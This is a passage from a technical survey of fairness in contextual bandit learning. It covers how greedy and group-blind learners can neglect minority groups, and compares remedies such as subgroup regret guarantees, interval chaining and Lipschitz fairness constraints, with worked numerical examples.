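Not meeting a sufficient condition for success does not prove that greedy learning fails, but the decoy test settles the question here. Suppose each arm has its own weight on the 0/1 label, features are bounded, and arm 2 is truly best for at least some members. Now consider a model that is correct except that it sets arm 2's weight on the label so low that arm 2 looks worse than arm 1 for every member. Under this model, non-members get the right arm, all members get arm 1, and every observed reward matches the prediction. The model is therefore a decoy, and only prior knowledge that the weight can't be so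 low would rule it out, however much the other features vary.

All of the resulting loss falls on the minority, and the risk depends on the initial data for that group. Suppose arm 1 succeeds for 40% of minority members and arm 2 for 60%. After ten trials of arm 2 on minority members, its observed success rate is below 40% about 5% of the time. After fifty trials, this happens about 0.1% of the time.

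### Why random noise does not describe a category

The theorems about perturbed contexts would avoid this problem by adding normal noise to every number, including the label. That is reasonable for a driver's distance from a bridge, but a recorded sex, race or diagnosis takes a few fixed values. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 could turn a label of 1 into 1.08 or 0.94, and the theorems assume that the person's expected reward shifts accordingly, which has no meaning for a category.

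A sharper version of these theorems has the same limitation. Sivakumar, Wu and Banerjee (2020), in *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits*, again let an adversary choose contexts before normal noise shifts them. Their greedy learner re-estimates θ at the start of periods that double in length, using only data from the previous period. Apart from logarithms, its regret after a warm start is at most of order

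w√T / σ

where w, the Gaussian width, measures how many kinds of error in θ are still possible. With no prior knowledge about θ, w is of order √d. The earlier bound of Kannan and colleagues had σ² in the denominator. For ten features, σ = 0.05 and a million people, with every constant set to 1, the bound falls from about 1.3 million to about 63,000, or 0.06 per person.

The improvement is larger when each arm has its own weights. The warm start now grows in proportion to 1/σ⁴ instead of 1/σ¹². At σ = 0.1, that factor is 10,000 instead of a trillion. Multiplying it by w² gives about 100,000 initial trials per arm with ten features.

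Prior knowledge about θ lowers w. If only s of the d weights are nonzero, w is of order √(s log d). With 1,000 features, five of them relevant, this is about 6 instead of 32. The data then need to vary only in directions where θ̂ could still be wrong, but the learner must also know a suitable norm of the true weights.

The proof relies on noise in every number in the context, which gives the chosen contexts a variance of at least order σ²/log k in each direction, where k is the number of arms. A group label without noise has no such guarantee, so a better dependence on σ doesn't help. Assuming that most weights are zero could help, because a learner that assumes group membership has no effect doesn't need data on it. But that assumption may be false, and a learner that never tries the arm on members cannot test it.

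### Results that allow categories

Other theorems cover finite sets of contexts without added noise, but they apply to learners that explore. Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit*, give the example of a recommender system that sorts its users into finitely many groups. Their model has one shared θ. If the contexts of the best arms for each group together span every direction, the regret of a LinUCB-type algorithm eventually stops growing. If they don't, no algorithm that does well on every problem can have regret growing more slowly than log T. Hao and colleagues call the earlier assumptions of covariate diversity and added noise "brittle".

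Wu, Yang and Shen (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Diverse Contexts*, proved a similar result for arms with separate weights. The regret of LinUCB-d, their variant of LinUCB, stays below a constant if each arm is best for some people, those people's features vary in every direction, and there is a minimum gap between the best arm and the next.

Both results allow the features to include a constant and a 0/1 group label. Under Wu and colleagues' condition, a model with both needs each arm to be best for some members of the group and some non-members. If arm 2 is best for no member, the learner must occasionally test it on members for no immediate benefit. Wu and colleagues argue that their condition is realistic because a small change in a person's features usually leaves the same arm best. That argument fits age or blood pressure better than a group label, which can't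 change by a small amount.

Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2021) compared these conditions in *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* and showed that covariate diversity neither implies nor follows from the condition that LinUCB needs. Covariate diversity can hold with only 2d different contexts, one pointing each way along every axis, although the paper says that a finite set needs at least 2^d. Ordinary categories fail to meet the condition because they don't point in opposite directions.

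| Condition | What must vary | Learner | Compatible with a constant and a 0/1 label for each arm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate diversity | People on both sides of every cut | Greedy, two arms | No |
| Normal noise | Every number in every context | Greedy | No |
| Independent contexts for each arm | Each arm's contexts, in every combination | Greedy | No, because a person's label is the same for every arm |
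| Hao and colleagues | Contexts of the best arms, taken together | LinUCB type | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | People for whom each arm is best | LinUCB-d | Yes |

The learners in the last two rows explore until they have found the best arms. After that, ordinary choices keep all the estimates accurate. A greedy learner may never reach that stage. When the important differences between people are categorical, varied data can shorten exploration but usually can't replace it.

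### Checking the data group by group

Greedy-First's test looks at the smallest eigenvalue of each arm's data matrix, pooled over everyone. An organisation that records group membership can make the test more specific. For each group and each arm, it could take three measurements:

1. **Variation within the group.** In each context x, put a single 1 in place of the constant term, the group label and any other feature that is the same for every member. Then add up x xᵀ over the group's members who received the arm, and find the smallest eigenvalue. It should grow roughly in proportion to the number of members who have arrived. If it has stopped growing, the system has stopped learning about that arm from that group.
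2. **Effective number of trials.** Take a typical member's context x and the arm's full data matrix A, which includes everybody, and compute 1 / (xᵀ A⁻¹ x). This is the number of direct trials on such a person that would give an equally precise prediction.
3. **Precision compared with the gap.** Check whether the prediction is precise enough to justify rejecting the arm. Hao and colleagues' algorithm acts greedily only when xᵀ A⁻¹ x is at most about Δ̂² / (2 log T) for rewards with variance 1, where Δ̂ is the estimated gap between the arm and the best one.

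Suppose the model has a constant and a group label, and 10,000 non-members but only four members have received arm 2. The effective number of trials is 10,000 for a non-member and four for a member. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the prediction for members has a standard error of 0.25. With an estimated gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, Hao and colleagues' rule would require about 690 effective trials before the system could safely ignore arm 2 for members. Members have only four, even though more than 10,000 people have received the arm.

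An arm that is bad for a group should receive few trials, so a low count is not always a fault. The third measurement distinguishes an arm ruled out by evidence from one that the system stopped trying without such evidence.

The first two measurements can also disagree. If the model leaves out the label, the effective number of trials in the example is 10,004 for everyone, although only four members have received arm 2. The prediction for members then comes almost entirely from other people's results. It is as reliable as 10,004 trials would make it only if the arm works equally well for both groups, and four trials are too few to check that.

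## When the learner cannot see group membership (2019 to 2025)

Exploration reduces reward only while the learner is uncertain about its arms, but pooling groups that need different arms keeps reducing reward until the learner can tell the groups apart.

### A loss that learning does not remove

Suppose 90% of a service's users get an average reward of 0.6 from arm 1 and 0.4 from arm 2, and the other 10% get the reverse. A group-blind learner sees only the averages for the whole population:

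- arm 1: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58
- arm 2: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

The learner settles on arm 1, and each minority user loses 0.2 units for as long as the system runs. With a million users, 100,000 of them in the minority, the total loss is about 20,000 units.

Exploring causes a much smaller loss. With an uncertainty margin of √(2 log T / n), the learner tries arm 2 at most about 4,300 times, because the two arms' averages differ by 0.16. Over all those trials, majority users lose a total of about 780 units and the few hundred minority users who receive arm 2 gain about 90, for a net loss of about 690.

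| Users | Net cost of exploring (at most) | Loss from pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 690 | 20,000 |
| 10 million | 810 | 200,000 |
| 100 million | 920 | 2,000,000 |

An engineer who compares the system with the best single arm to give everyone will see only the middle column. By that standard, the learner is nearly perfect, and a better exploration method could save at most a few hundred units.

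### What a label or a proxy changes

If the learner sees group membership and keeps separate estimates for each group, it faces two ordinary bandit problems, each with a gap of 0.2. Under the same rule, each group then loses at most about 550 units, down from 20,000 for the minority. The label helps here, unlike in the two-bridge example, because it shows which arm is better for a person. It helps only if the model gives it a separate weight for each arm.

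A proxy can partly replace group membership. Suppose the service doesn't record group membership but does record a feature that 80% of minority users and 5% of majority users have. Of a million users, 80,000 minority and 45,000 majority users have the feature. Arm 2 is better on average for these 125,000 people, so the learner gives it to them. The minority's loss falls to 4,000 units, but the majority users with the feature now lose 9,000 in total.

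If 10% of majority users had the feature, they would outnumber the minority users who have it by 90,000 to 80,000. Arm 1 would be better on average for people with the feature, so the learner would give everyone arm 1, as before. A proxy can therefore be clearly related to group membership without changing the learner's choices.

A learner may also be able to work out the groups itself. *Optimal Online Regret for Context-Lumpable Bandits* (2026) covers the case where S recognisable contexts, such as postcodes, fall into r blocks that respond alike and that the learner has to discover. With K arms, regret is at most of order √(r(S + K)T), ignoring logarithms, compared with √(SKT) for learning about each context separately. With 1,000 postcodes and two blocks, the first figure is about a fifth of the second when there are 50 arms, but the two are almost equal when there are only two arms.

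When the same people return many times, an algorithm can use their histories instead of a group label. *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) describes a method that learns from existing records and estimates a hidden variable for each person. For a group with share p of the population, the method's regret bound is about 1/√p times the bound with known membership. That factor is about 3 for a group of 10% and 10 for a group of 1%. According to the paper, larger subgroups could overwhelm small ones because the method optimises average regret.

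### What splitting the data costs a small group

A label helps only if the group is large enough to learn from. In *Getting too personal(ized)*, Li, Yee and colleagues (2020) simulated an educational system that chooses between two versions of a lesson, with the same reversed success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. They used Thompson sampling and ran each simulation 1,000 times. With 250 students, about 25 of them in the minority, the results were as follows:

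| What the learner sees | Minority students who got their better version |
|---|---|
| No features | 15% |
| Group membership | 57% |
| Group membership and four irrelevant features | Just under 50% |

Even with the label, the minority did only slightly better than with a coin toss, because 25 students provide so little data. The irrelevant features removed that advantage.

When one version was best for everybody, adding features brought no benefit and lowered the share of students who got that version by five to six percentage points. The drop was larger for smaller minorities. With ten features, the learner also treated similar students very differently. Among students who differed only in irrelevant features, the largest difference in the probability of getting a particular version averaged between 64 and 87 percentage points.

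Li, Yee and colleagues also resampled results from an online mathematics experiment with 320 students. The version that was better on average was worse for the students with the best previous scores, who made up 12% of the sample. Personalising the choice raised their homework completion rate by about 4.4 percentage points and lowered the overall rate by less than half a point. The designer has to decide whether to include a feature before knowing which of these situations applies.

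### When a company may not use demographic data

Privacy law can prevent a company from using data on group membership. In *Ethical Bandits*, Rombach, Liberali and Li (2025) argue that a ban on using sensitive data can harm the minorities it is meant to protect. Their marketing paper, dated 3 July 2025, considers a news site that can feature only a few of its articles. If the site can't tell its readers apart, it learns to feature whatever the majority clicks on.

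Rombach and colleagues simulated this with a log of about 45 million visits to Yahoo's front page over ten days in May 2009. Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random, so the log gives an unbiased estimate of each article's click rate in each group. They used one variable related to age or gender to divide visitors into groups of 71%, 16% and 12%.

The group-blind learner keeps one estimate per article, while the fully informed learner keeps one for each combination of article and group. Both use Thompson sampling. The table shows how well the featured articles suited each group, on a scale where 1 is the group's favourite article and 0 its least favourite. Clicks are totals for the last 50,000 of 500,000 simulated visits, averaged over ten runs.

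| Learner | Majority | Intermediate | Minority | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 3,017 |
| Group-blind | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 2,708 |
| Egalitarian | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 2,622 |
| Utilitarian | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2,566 |
| Proportional | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2,572 |

The ban on group data cut the minority's score by more than half and also cut the site's clicks by about 10%. When every group liked the same articles, all the learners did about equally well.

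The last three rows show the proposed remedy, "stochastic blinding". A separate module, run for example by a data protection office, has access to each visitor's group and estimates what each group likes. It gives the recommendation system only a probability for each article, and the system uses these to pick an article at random, without information about who is visiting. The egalitarian rule sets the probabilities to maximise the lowest group score, the utilitarian rule the sum of the scores, and the proportional rule their product.

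This remedy can't match the fully informed learner, because every visitor gets an article from the same draw. Improving the minority's chances therefore means showing the majority fewer of the articles it prefers. The utilitarian rule also adds group scores without weighting them by group size, so one minority visitor counts almost six times as much as one majority visitor. If every visitor counted equally, the average score would be 0.92 for the group-blind learner and 0.78 for the utilitarian rule.

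The legal argument also has gaps. The separate module still has to collect and process group data, so the remedy would not satisfy a law that forbids any such use. Rombach and colleagues cite Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, but age and gender are not among the sensitive categories they list from it. Their group-blind learner also ignores every other feature of the visitor. A real site could use permitted features, such as reading history, as proxies for group membership, and would probably lose less. The main results come from one batch of the Yahoo data, and the simulation holds click rates constant.

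### Wider gaps from old records

A learner that sees group membership can still produce unequal results. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained policies on fixed records of past choices and rewards, and included the sensitive feature in the context. Such a learner never explores, so any gap between groups comes from the records and from how the learner uses them.

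Three of the four datasets that Guo and colleagues used are classification benchmarks. They turned these into bandit problems, as Bietti and colleagues had done, by giving a reward of 1 for a correct label (such as income above or below $50,000). The datasets cover income (48,759 people), drug use (1,876) and student grades (2,392). Guo and colleagues generated records from each with three logging policies. One chose labels at random, another picked the same label 90% of the time, and the third was a mediocre trained policy.

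They then optimised average reward, first without restrictions and then with a limit ε on the gap between two groups:

maximise V(π) subject to |V₀(π) − V₁(π)| ≤ ε

V(π) is the average reward of policy π over everyone, and V₀ and V₁ are its averages for the two groups. The results with random logging were as follows:

| Data and grouping | Gap in the records | Gap after optimising | Gap with the constraint (limit) | Average reward without and with the constraint |
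|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 0.003 | 0.165 | 0.061 (0.07) | 0.792, 0.801 |
| Income, by race | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.058 (0.05) | 0.805, 0.798 |
| Drug use, by gender | 0.021 | 0.089 | 0.046 (0.03) | 0.470, 0.489 |
| Drug use, by education | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.033 (0.03) | 0.526, 0.521 |
| Grades, by parents' education | 0.021 | 0.138 | 0.049 (0.07) | 0.611, 0.612 |

(One table in the paper labels the 0.165 gap as race, but three others give it as gender.)

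The increase in the gap from 0.003 to 0.165 looks dramatic partly because the gap had to start near zero, since random guessing between two labels is right half the time for everyone. Optimisation then raised reward from about 0.50 to 0.90 in one group and to 0.74 in the other. Because this is a gap in reward rather than regret, even the best possible policy might not close it. The reward counts correct guesses about people's incomes, which don't benefit those people, so the gap measures accuracy more than welfare.

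Optimisation can narrow gaps as well as widen them. In the drug data, the gap between education groups shrank from 0.131 to 0.072 when the old policy had picked one label 90% of the time.

While the gap exceeds the limit, Guo and colleagues' algorithm gradually shifts weight from the better-off group's rewards to the worse-off group's. This usually lowered average reward only slightly, and the differences in the table's last column are small compared with the variation between runs. The largest drop, from 0.787 to 0.709, came with a limit of 0.05 on the income gap by gender and records that mostly contained one label. RobinHood, an earlier method that tries to guarantee the limit with high probability, could lower average reward much more. On the drug data by education, it reduced the gap mainly by serving both groups badly, and its average reward was 0.137, compared with about 0.25 for random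 guessing among the four labels.

The fourth dataset is a log of 320,120 reminders to collect a prescription, where the arms are 12 possible sending times. In the log, 73% of women and 69% of men responded. Guo and colleagues estimated that the unconstrained policy would raise these rates to 80% and 73%, and the constrained one to 79% and 75%. They did not test these estimates by sending reminders. They also treated the original sending times as random, although the service had sent each message as soon as the medicine was ready.

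### A guarantee for every subgroup

A limit on the gap can be met by making the better-off group worse off. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, object to this in settings such as medicine, where each group wants accurate decisions more than equal ones. They ask instead that the system serve each group nearly as well as the best available rule for that group. The group's regret is

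(the system's total loss on members of g) − (the total loss of the best rule for g on the same people)

With separate groups, a designer could run one learner for each. But people belong to several groups at once, and ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024 combinations, many with few members. Blum and Lykouris therefore use a technique called sleeping experts:

1. Take every rule that might suit a group, and make a separate copy of it for each group and one for the whole population.
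2. When a person arrives, wake only the copies that belong to that person's groups, along with the copies for the whole population.
3. Choose among the awake copies at random, in proportion to their weights.
4. Afterwards, raise the weight of copies that have done better than the system as a whole on the rounds when they were awake.

If the learner sees after each decision how every rule would have done, the regret of a group with T(g) members is at most of order √(T(g) log N), where N is the number of copies. In the example with reversed arms, the rules are "always arm 1" and "always arm 2", so there are six copies. For 100,000 minority users, √(100,000 × log 6) is about 420, compared with a loss of 20,000 for the group-blind learner. The method requires each person's group membership, so it can't help where that information is missing.

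The guarantee is much weaker when feedback is one-sided, as it is for a lender. Blum and Lykouris analyse a slightly harsher version, in which the learner incurs a loss of 1 each time it requests an outcome, so requesting outcomes for n people out of T adds a loss of n. The regret on those n people is about √n, and each of them represents T/n people, so the total regret is about T/√n. The two amounts are equal when n = T^(2/3), which is 10,000 people in a million.

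They give three methods, and none is best in every case. The table shows the bounds for a million people and ten groups, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Feedback and method | Regret grows as | Group of 100,000 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | √T(g) | 320 | 32 |
| One-sided, separate learner for each combination of groups | 2^(10/3) × T(g)^(2/3) | 21,700 | 1,000 |
| One-sided, one random question per 100 people | T^(1/6) × √T(g) | 3,200 | 320 |
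| One-sided, questions timed by group size | 10 × T(g)^(3/4) | 56,000 | 1,800 |

Nobody can lose more than 1, so two of the three one-sided bounds are uninformative for a group of 1,000. The third allows an average loss of up to 0.32 per member, and that limit rises as the rest of the population grows.

Whether one policy can serve every group well also depends on the loss. Suppose two groups of loan applicants overlap, with 20% of each group belonging to both. Outside the overlap, everyone in group A repays and everyone in group B defaults. Inside it, half repay and nothing predicts which. Each group wants to minimise the average of its false positive rate (defaulters approved) and false negative rate (repayers refused). A's best rule refuses everyone in the overlap and B's approves them all, and each rule gives its own group an average error of 1/18. Any shared policy leaves at least one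 group with an average error of 1/4 or more, even with unlimited data. This conflict can't arise when each mistake counts equally for every group the person belongs to.

The guarantee also covers only the groups that someone has listed. In one of Blum and Lykouris's examples, a rule makes no mistakes on half of the population and is always wrong on the other half. The only listed groups are the second half and the whole population. Although the algorithm was designed to keep averages from hiding a group's results, it judges the rule on its overall record and gives it little weight, even for people in the first half. Over a million people, this adds at least about 50,000 units of loss.

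Later research keeps the same approach. *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (2024) defines a group as a set of contexts, so the learner can infer membership from the features it observes. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) still relies on sleeping experts.

### Evidence from a live system

None of these studies measured how a group-blind bandit in live use affects demographic groups. The closest evidence comes from an online science tutor run by CK-12, an American non-profit. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tutor chooses help for students who answer a question incorrectly. For each question, the tutor first showed hints and explanations at random, then used whichever worked best on average across all students.

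In a live test of more than 166,000 practice sessions, this pooled policy did better than random choice in all six courses. In biology, the share of students who got the question right on their second attempt rose from 58.5% to 68.3%.

Schmucker and colleagues then used past data to test whether choosing help according to 20 student features, such as ability and response time, would improve results further. It made a significant difference for only four of about 7,500 hints and explanations. The effects of some varied with students' ability, but that matters only if it changes which one is best. A hint that helps weaker students a lot and stronger students a little can still be the best choice for both.

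All 20 features describe behaviour or circumstances, such as whether a teacher had assigned the session, and none records race, gender or income. The test could also have missed a small group with different needs. With 500 trials of each of two hints, a 10% minority would account for about 50 trials of each. If the hints' true success rates in that group were 0.6 and 0.4, the observed difference would typically be off by about 0.1, which is too imprecise to identify one real reversal among thousands of hints.

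## Fairness rules that force or create exploration (2016 to 2026)

The remedies so far apply to a learner's average results for a group. Another family of rules, dating from 2016, restricts each individual's chance of being chosen in each round. Such a rule can force the learner to explore by forbidding it to favour one option over another until it has good evidence that the favoured option is better.

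Exploration affects people differently depending on whether they are the people served or the arms. When a navigation service picks a bridge for a driver, the driver is the person served and the bridges are the arms. A driver whom the service sends over an uncertain bridge may arrive late. When a lender with one loan to give picks among several applicants, the applicants are the arms, and an applicant whom the lender picks in order to learn gets the loan. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, distinguish "user-level" fairness, for people served, from "item-level" fairness, for arms.

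### Treating uncertain applicants alike

The best-known rule for arms is merit-based. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning*, applied it to a lender that sees one applicant from each of k groups in every round and can fund only one. Each group has its own unknown weights, because a college degree, for example, may predict repayment better in one group than in another. The rule, from a companion paper of 2016, covers every pair of applicants i and j:

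if θᵢ · xᵢ > θⱼ · xⱼ, then P(choose i) ≥ P(choose j)

The learner must satisfy this in all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner that knew the weights could do so by always picking the best applicant, and one that knew nothing could do so by picking uniformly at random. Standard algorithms break the rule while they learn. LinUCB may favour a weaker applicant because it has little data on that applicant's group, and a greedy learner may do so because its estimate is wrong.

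The hiring example shows how the rule forces exploration. After two unlucky hires, firms estimated the minority's weight at 0.19, although the true weight was 1. Suppose a minority candidate now scores 6. The predicted skill is about 1.1, but with only two hires as evidence, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 6.3. Two majority candidates also apply, and the firm knows their skills are 6 and 2.

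The minority candidate may be the best of the three, so their chance must be at least as high as that of the candidate with a skill of 6. They may also be the worst, so their chance can't be higher than that of the candidate with a skill of 2. The firm can satisfy both requirements only by giving each candidate one chance in three.

A greedy firm would never hire from the minority again, whereas this firm soon collects the data to correct its estimate. However, one uncertain candidate forces it to treat everyone alike, including two people whose order it already knows. The skill of the person hired therefore averages (6 + 6 + 2) / 3, or about 4.7, when the firm could have hired someone with a skill of 6.

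### Interval chaining and its cost

Joseph and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called interval chaining:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each applicant's expected reward.
2. Find the applicant whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. Add every applicant whose interval overlaps that one, then everyone whose interval overlaps one of theirs, and so on until the chain stops growing.
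4. Pick a member of the chain at random, with equal chances.

If the intervals contain the true values, a better applicant can't be outside the chain while a worse one is inside it. The algorithm picks only from the chain and gives everyone in it the same chance, so it obeys the rule.

Chaining increases regret for two reasons. A chain of k intervals can span k interval widths, so the person chosen may be much worse than the best applicant. The algorithm also spreads its choices over the whole chain, so it learns slowly about each group. Joseph and colleagues proved that a version called RidgeFair has regret of at most order d√(k³T), ignoring logarithmic factors. That is up to k√d times the best rate without the fairness rule, or up to 20 times for ten groups and four features. The 2016 paper's bound grew as T^(4/5), which is about 63,000 at a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

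Some of the regret that the rule adds is unavoidable. The 2016 paper proved that, even without contexts, every learner that obeys the rule has regret of at least order k³ on some problem. In simulations with two features and 1,000 rounds, adding groups made the chains longer, until interval chaining was choosing almost at random.

Joseph and colleagues also examined whom an ordinary learner's mistakes affect. In their simulation, the quality of applicants in one group depends only on the first of two features. The two features are always equal for 90% of that group, so data on these people can't show which feature matters. The features differ for the other 10%, but quality has the same distribution in both subgroups.

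They ran a simplified LinUCB a million times, for 25 rounds each. When it made mistakes involving this group, it was nearly seven times as likely to wrongly pass over members of the larger subgroup as members of the smaller one. Its estimates for the smaller subgroup were less certain, so its uncertainty margin favoured that subgroup. The exploring algorithm in the résumé-screening study selected more Black and Hispanic applicants for a similar reason.

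Interval chaining showed no such imbalance in the same simulation, but the rule does not guarantee this. It compares applicants only within a round, so a learner could fund the best applicant outright when that applicant comes from one subgroup and draw lots when the best applicant comes from the other.

### Fairness in every possible context

Zhang and Wang made the rule stricter. Their main example is a video platform that picks one creator's video for each viewer, so the creators are the arms and the viewer supplies the context. One creator may have a higher chance of being picked than another only if their true expected reward is higher, so equally good creators must get equal chances. This must hold for every possible viewer, including kinds who rarely or never arrive.

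Without the rule, the best achievable regret in their linear model is of order log T. With it, they proved that the best achievable regret is of order log² T. With every constant set to 1, that raises regret from 14 to 191 for a million viewers and from 18 to 339 for 100 million. The extra factor arises as follows:

1. The learner may favour an arm only when its lead is too large to be a chance result. In round t this takes a lead of order √(log T / t), and the learner chooses at random among arms that are closer than that.
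2. The margin condition, which limits the number of close calls, makes the share of viewers with so small a gap proportional to the same quantity.
3. Choosing at random for these viewers also loses an amount of that order. The expected loss in round t is the product, which is of order log T / t.
4. Summing 1/t over all rounds gives another factor of log T, so the total is of order log² T.

An unrestricted learner avoids the extra factor because it can act on its best guess immediately. Zhang and Wang call the set of unresolved cases a "Fairness-Induced Confusion Zone". Their lower bound applies to any learner that keeps its probability of ever breaking the rule to about 1/T.

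The extra regret is small compared with the √T rates of other settings, but the model makes learning fairly easy. It assumes that every creator (arm) is clearly the best choice for some varied set of viewers, so ordinary choices keep supplying data on all of them. The model doesn't cover creators who are no viewer's favourite.

Zhang and Wang also showed that low regret is weak evidence that a platform follows the rule. Someone who tampers with a small total amount of reward, for instance by faking clicks, can make the learner treat creators unfairly in a fixed share of all rounds without changing how fast regret grows. When two creators are almost equally good, showing one far more often than the other barely reduces the platform's reward, but the neglected creator can lose most of their audience.

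### Ranking people within their own group

Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, question the assumption behind merit-based rules that reward is a fair measure of merit. Past discrimination may have lowered one group's rewards, and some rewards, such as citation counts in different academic fields, are not comparable. They propose choosing the candidate with the highest relative rank, which is the share of the candidate's own group with a lower expected reward.

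Suppose expected skill is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, and the mean is 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. A candidate from the first group with a skill of 6 ranks above 69% of that group. A candidate from the second group with a skill of 5 ranks above 84% of that group, so the policy picks the second candidate, whose expected skill is one unit lower. The merit-based rule would forbid this choice once the weights were known.

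Grazzi and colleagues' learner is greedy. It estimates the weights from the first half of its records, uses the contexts in the second half to estimate each candidate's rank within their group, and picks the candidate with the highest rank. It has no exploration phase, but a bad estimate can't exclude a group. If the learner underestimates the reward of every member of a group by 5 units, their ranks stay the same. With one candidate from each of K groups, the learner picks each group's candidate with probability 1/K, however wrong the weights are.

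This argument requires expected rewards to vary continuously within each group, so that there are ranks to compare, and candidates from different groups to be independent of one another. It therefore relies on variety among people differently from covariate diversity, which requires people on both sides of every possible cut to vary. The total rank lost over T rounds is then at most of order K³ + √(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary regret in reward can still grow in proportion to T when the groups differ, because the policy passes over candidates with higher rewards by design.

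Grazzi and colleagues tested a version for mixed pools on US census data. In each round the learner saw ten random people from the six largest ethnic groups, and the reward was an estimate of income. The fair learner selected about the same percentage of candidates from every group and had the smallest loss in rank. An ordinary greedy learner and an algorithm related to LinUCB both selected smaller percentages from four of the six groups. The fair learner earned more ordinary reward than random choice did.

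The income estimates came from a linear formula, so the model's main assumption held by construction. The regret guarantee also weakens when groups are small. If the smallest group is a tenth of the size it would have under equal shares, the bound's main term roughly triples and another term grows about thirtyfold.

### Similar people, similar chances

The next rule protects people served. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork and colleagues argued that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off violates this, because it accepts one applicant and rejects another with almost the same finances. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, made this principle a constraint on a bandit with two arms. If p(x) is the chance that a person with context x gets arm 1, then for any two contexts

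|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The constant L limits how steeply the chance can change, and a smaller L is stricter. This Lipschitz condition applies to chances, not outcomes, so two similar people may still receive different arms.

The best policy without the limit jumps from arm 2 to arm 1 at the decision boundary, where the arms are equally good. With the limit, it has to climb gradually, so people near the boundary get an arm at random. Suppose each person has one score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and arm 1 is better than arm 2 by the score minus 0.5. With L = 5, the best permitted policy is a ramp from 0.4 to 0.6:

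| Score | Better arm | Chance of arm 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Arm 2 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.45 | Arm 2 | 25% | 0.0125 |
| 0.50 | Equal | 50% | 0 |
| 0.55 | Arm 1 | 75% | 0.0125 |
| 0.60 | Arm 1 | 100% | 0 |

The ramp covers 20% of people. Their chance of getting the worse arm averages 25%, so 5% of the population gets it. Those people lose 1/30 on average, so the average loss across the whole population is 1/600, or about 1,670 units for a million people. For any L above 1 in this example, the share who get the worse arm is 1/(4L) and the average loss is 1/(24L²). Doubling L halves the number of people affected and cuts the average loss to a quarter. Xue and colleagues proved that the loss also shrinks like 1/L² with more features, once L is large enough.

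This loss continues even after the learner has nothing left to learn, unlike the loss from exploring. Xue and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that obeys the limit, so their regret figures exclude this loss.

### How the ramp produces data

A greedy learner with accurate estimates never gives arm 1 to anyone who scores below 0.5. With the ramp, about 25,000 such people in a million receive it. Each arm therefore keeps collecting data from people on both sides of the boundary, and Xue and colleagues use this variety to prove that a greedy learner can succeed. Their algorithm works as follows:

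1. Choose by coin toss for an initial period. In their simulations this lasted about 2√(T log(4T)) rounds, which would be about 7,800 for a million people.
2. Estimate each arm's weights by ridge regression and locate the boundary between the arms.
3. Find the chances for all past people that maximise estimated reward without breaking the limit, which is a linear program, and extend these chances to every possible context.
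4. Use this policy until the number of rounds has doubled, then return to step 2.

The limit only partly explains the algorithm's success. The proof also relies on the coin-toss period and assumes that the boundary runs through the interior of the range of contexts, so that each arm is better for some people. In the example above, a greedy learner without the limit would also get data on both arms, from the people on either side of 0.5.

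The limit also does not make a learner stop choosing an inferior arm. Giving everyone that arm treats similar people identically, so it satisfies the limit. The merit-based rule would not allow a learner to abandon an arm on such weak evidence.

If all the features are categorical, there may be nobody on the ramp, so the greedy learner gets no extra data. For such populations, Xue and colleagues propose a different algorithm that adds optimism about uncertain arms, as LinUCB does. A 0/1 group label also weakens the protection. Two people who differ only in the label are a distance of 1 apart, so any L of 1 or more lets the system assign one of them to arm 1 and the other to arm 2 with certainty.

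### The extra cost with four or more features

The limit makes the best policy depend not only on which arm is better for each person but also on how many people are on each side of the boundary, because the ramp should favour the more crowded side. With one feature, the boundary is a single point, and the learner needs to find only one number, the chance of arm 1 at that point. With d features, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and the best chance of arm 1 may vary along it.

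After n people, the error from estimating these chances is of order n^(−1/(d−1)) when d is at least 4. Adding this up over T rounds gives regret of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)). With fewer features, regret is of order √T. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Features | Regret grows as | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | √T | 1,000 |
| 4 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 6 | T^(4/5) | 63,000 |
| 10 | T^(8/9) | 215,000 |

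Xue and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on these rates. Their proof keeps the difference between the arms fixed and changes only how people are spread near the boundary, so the lower bound applies even to a learner that knows the exact weights. The lower bound holds for L below 1, and the upper bound holds for L below a constant that the paper doesn't specify, so the rates may not apply to the L = 5 example.

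In most of the simulations with four features, regret grew only about as fast as √T. The designs were symmetric, so the best chance was one half everywhere on the boundary and there was little to learn. Adding a category whose frequency varied from place to place made regret grow roughly as T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

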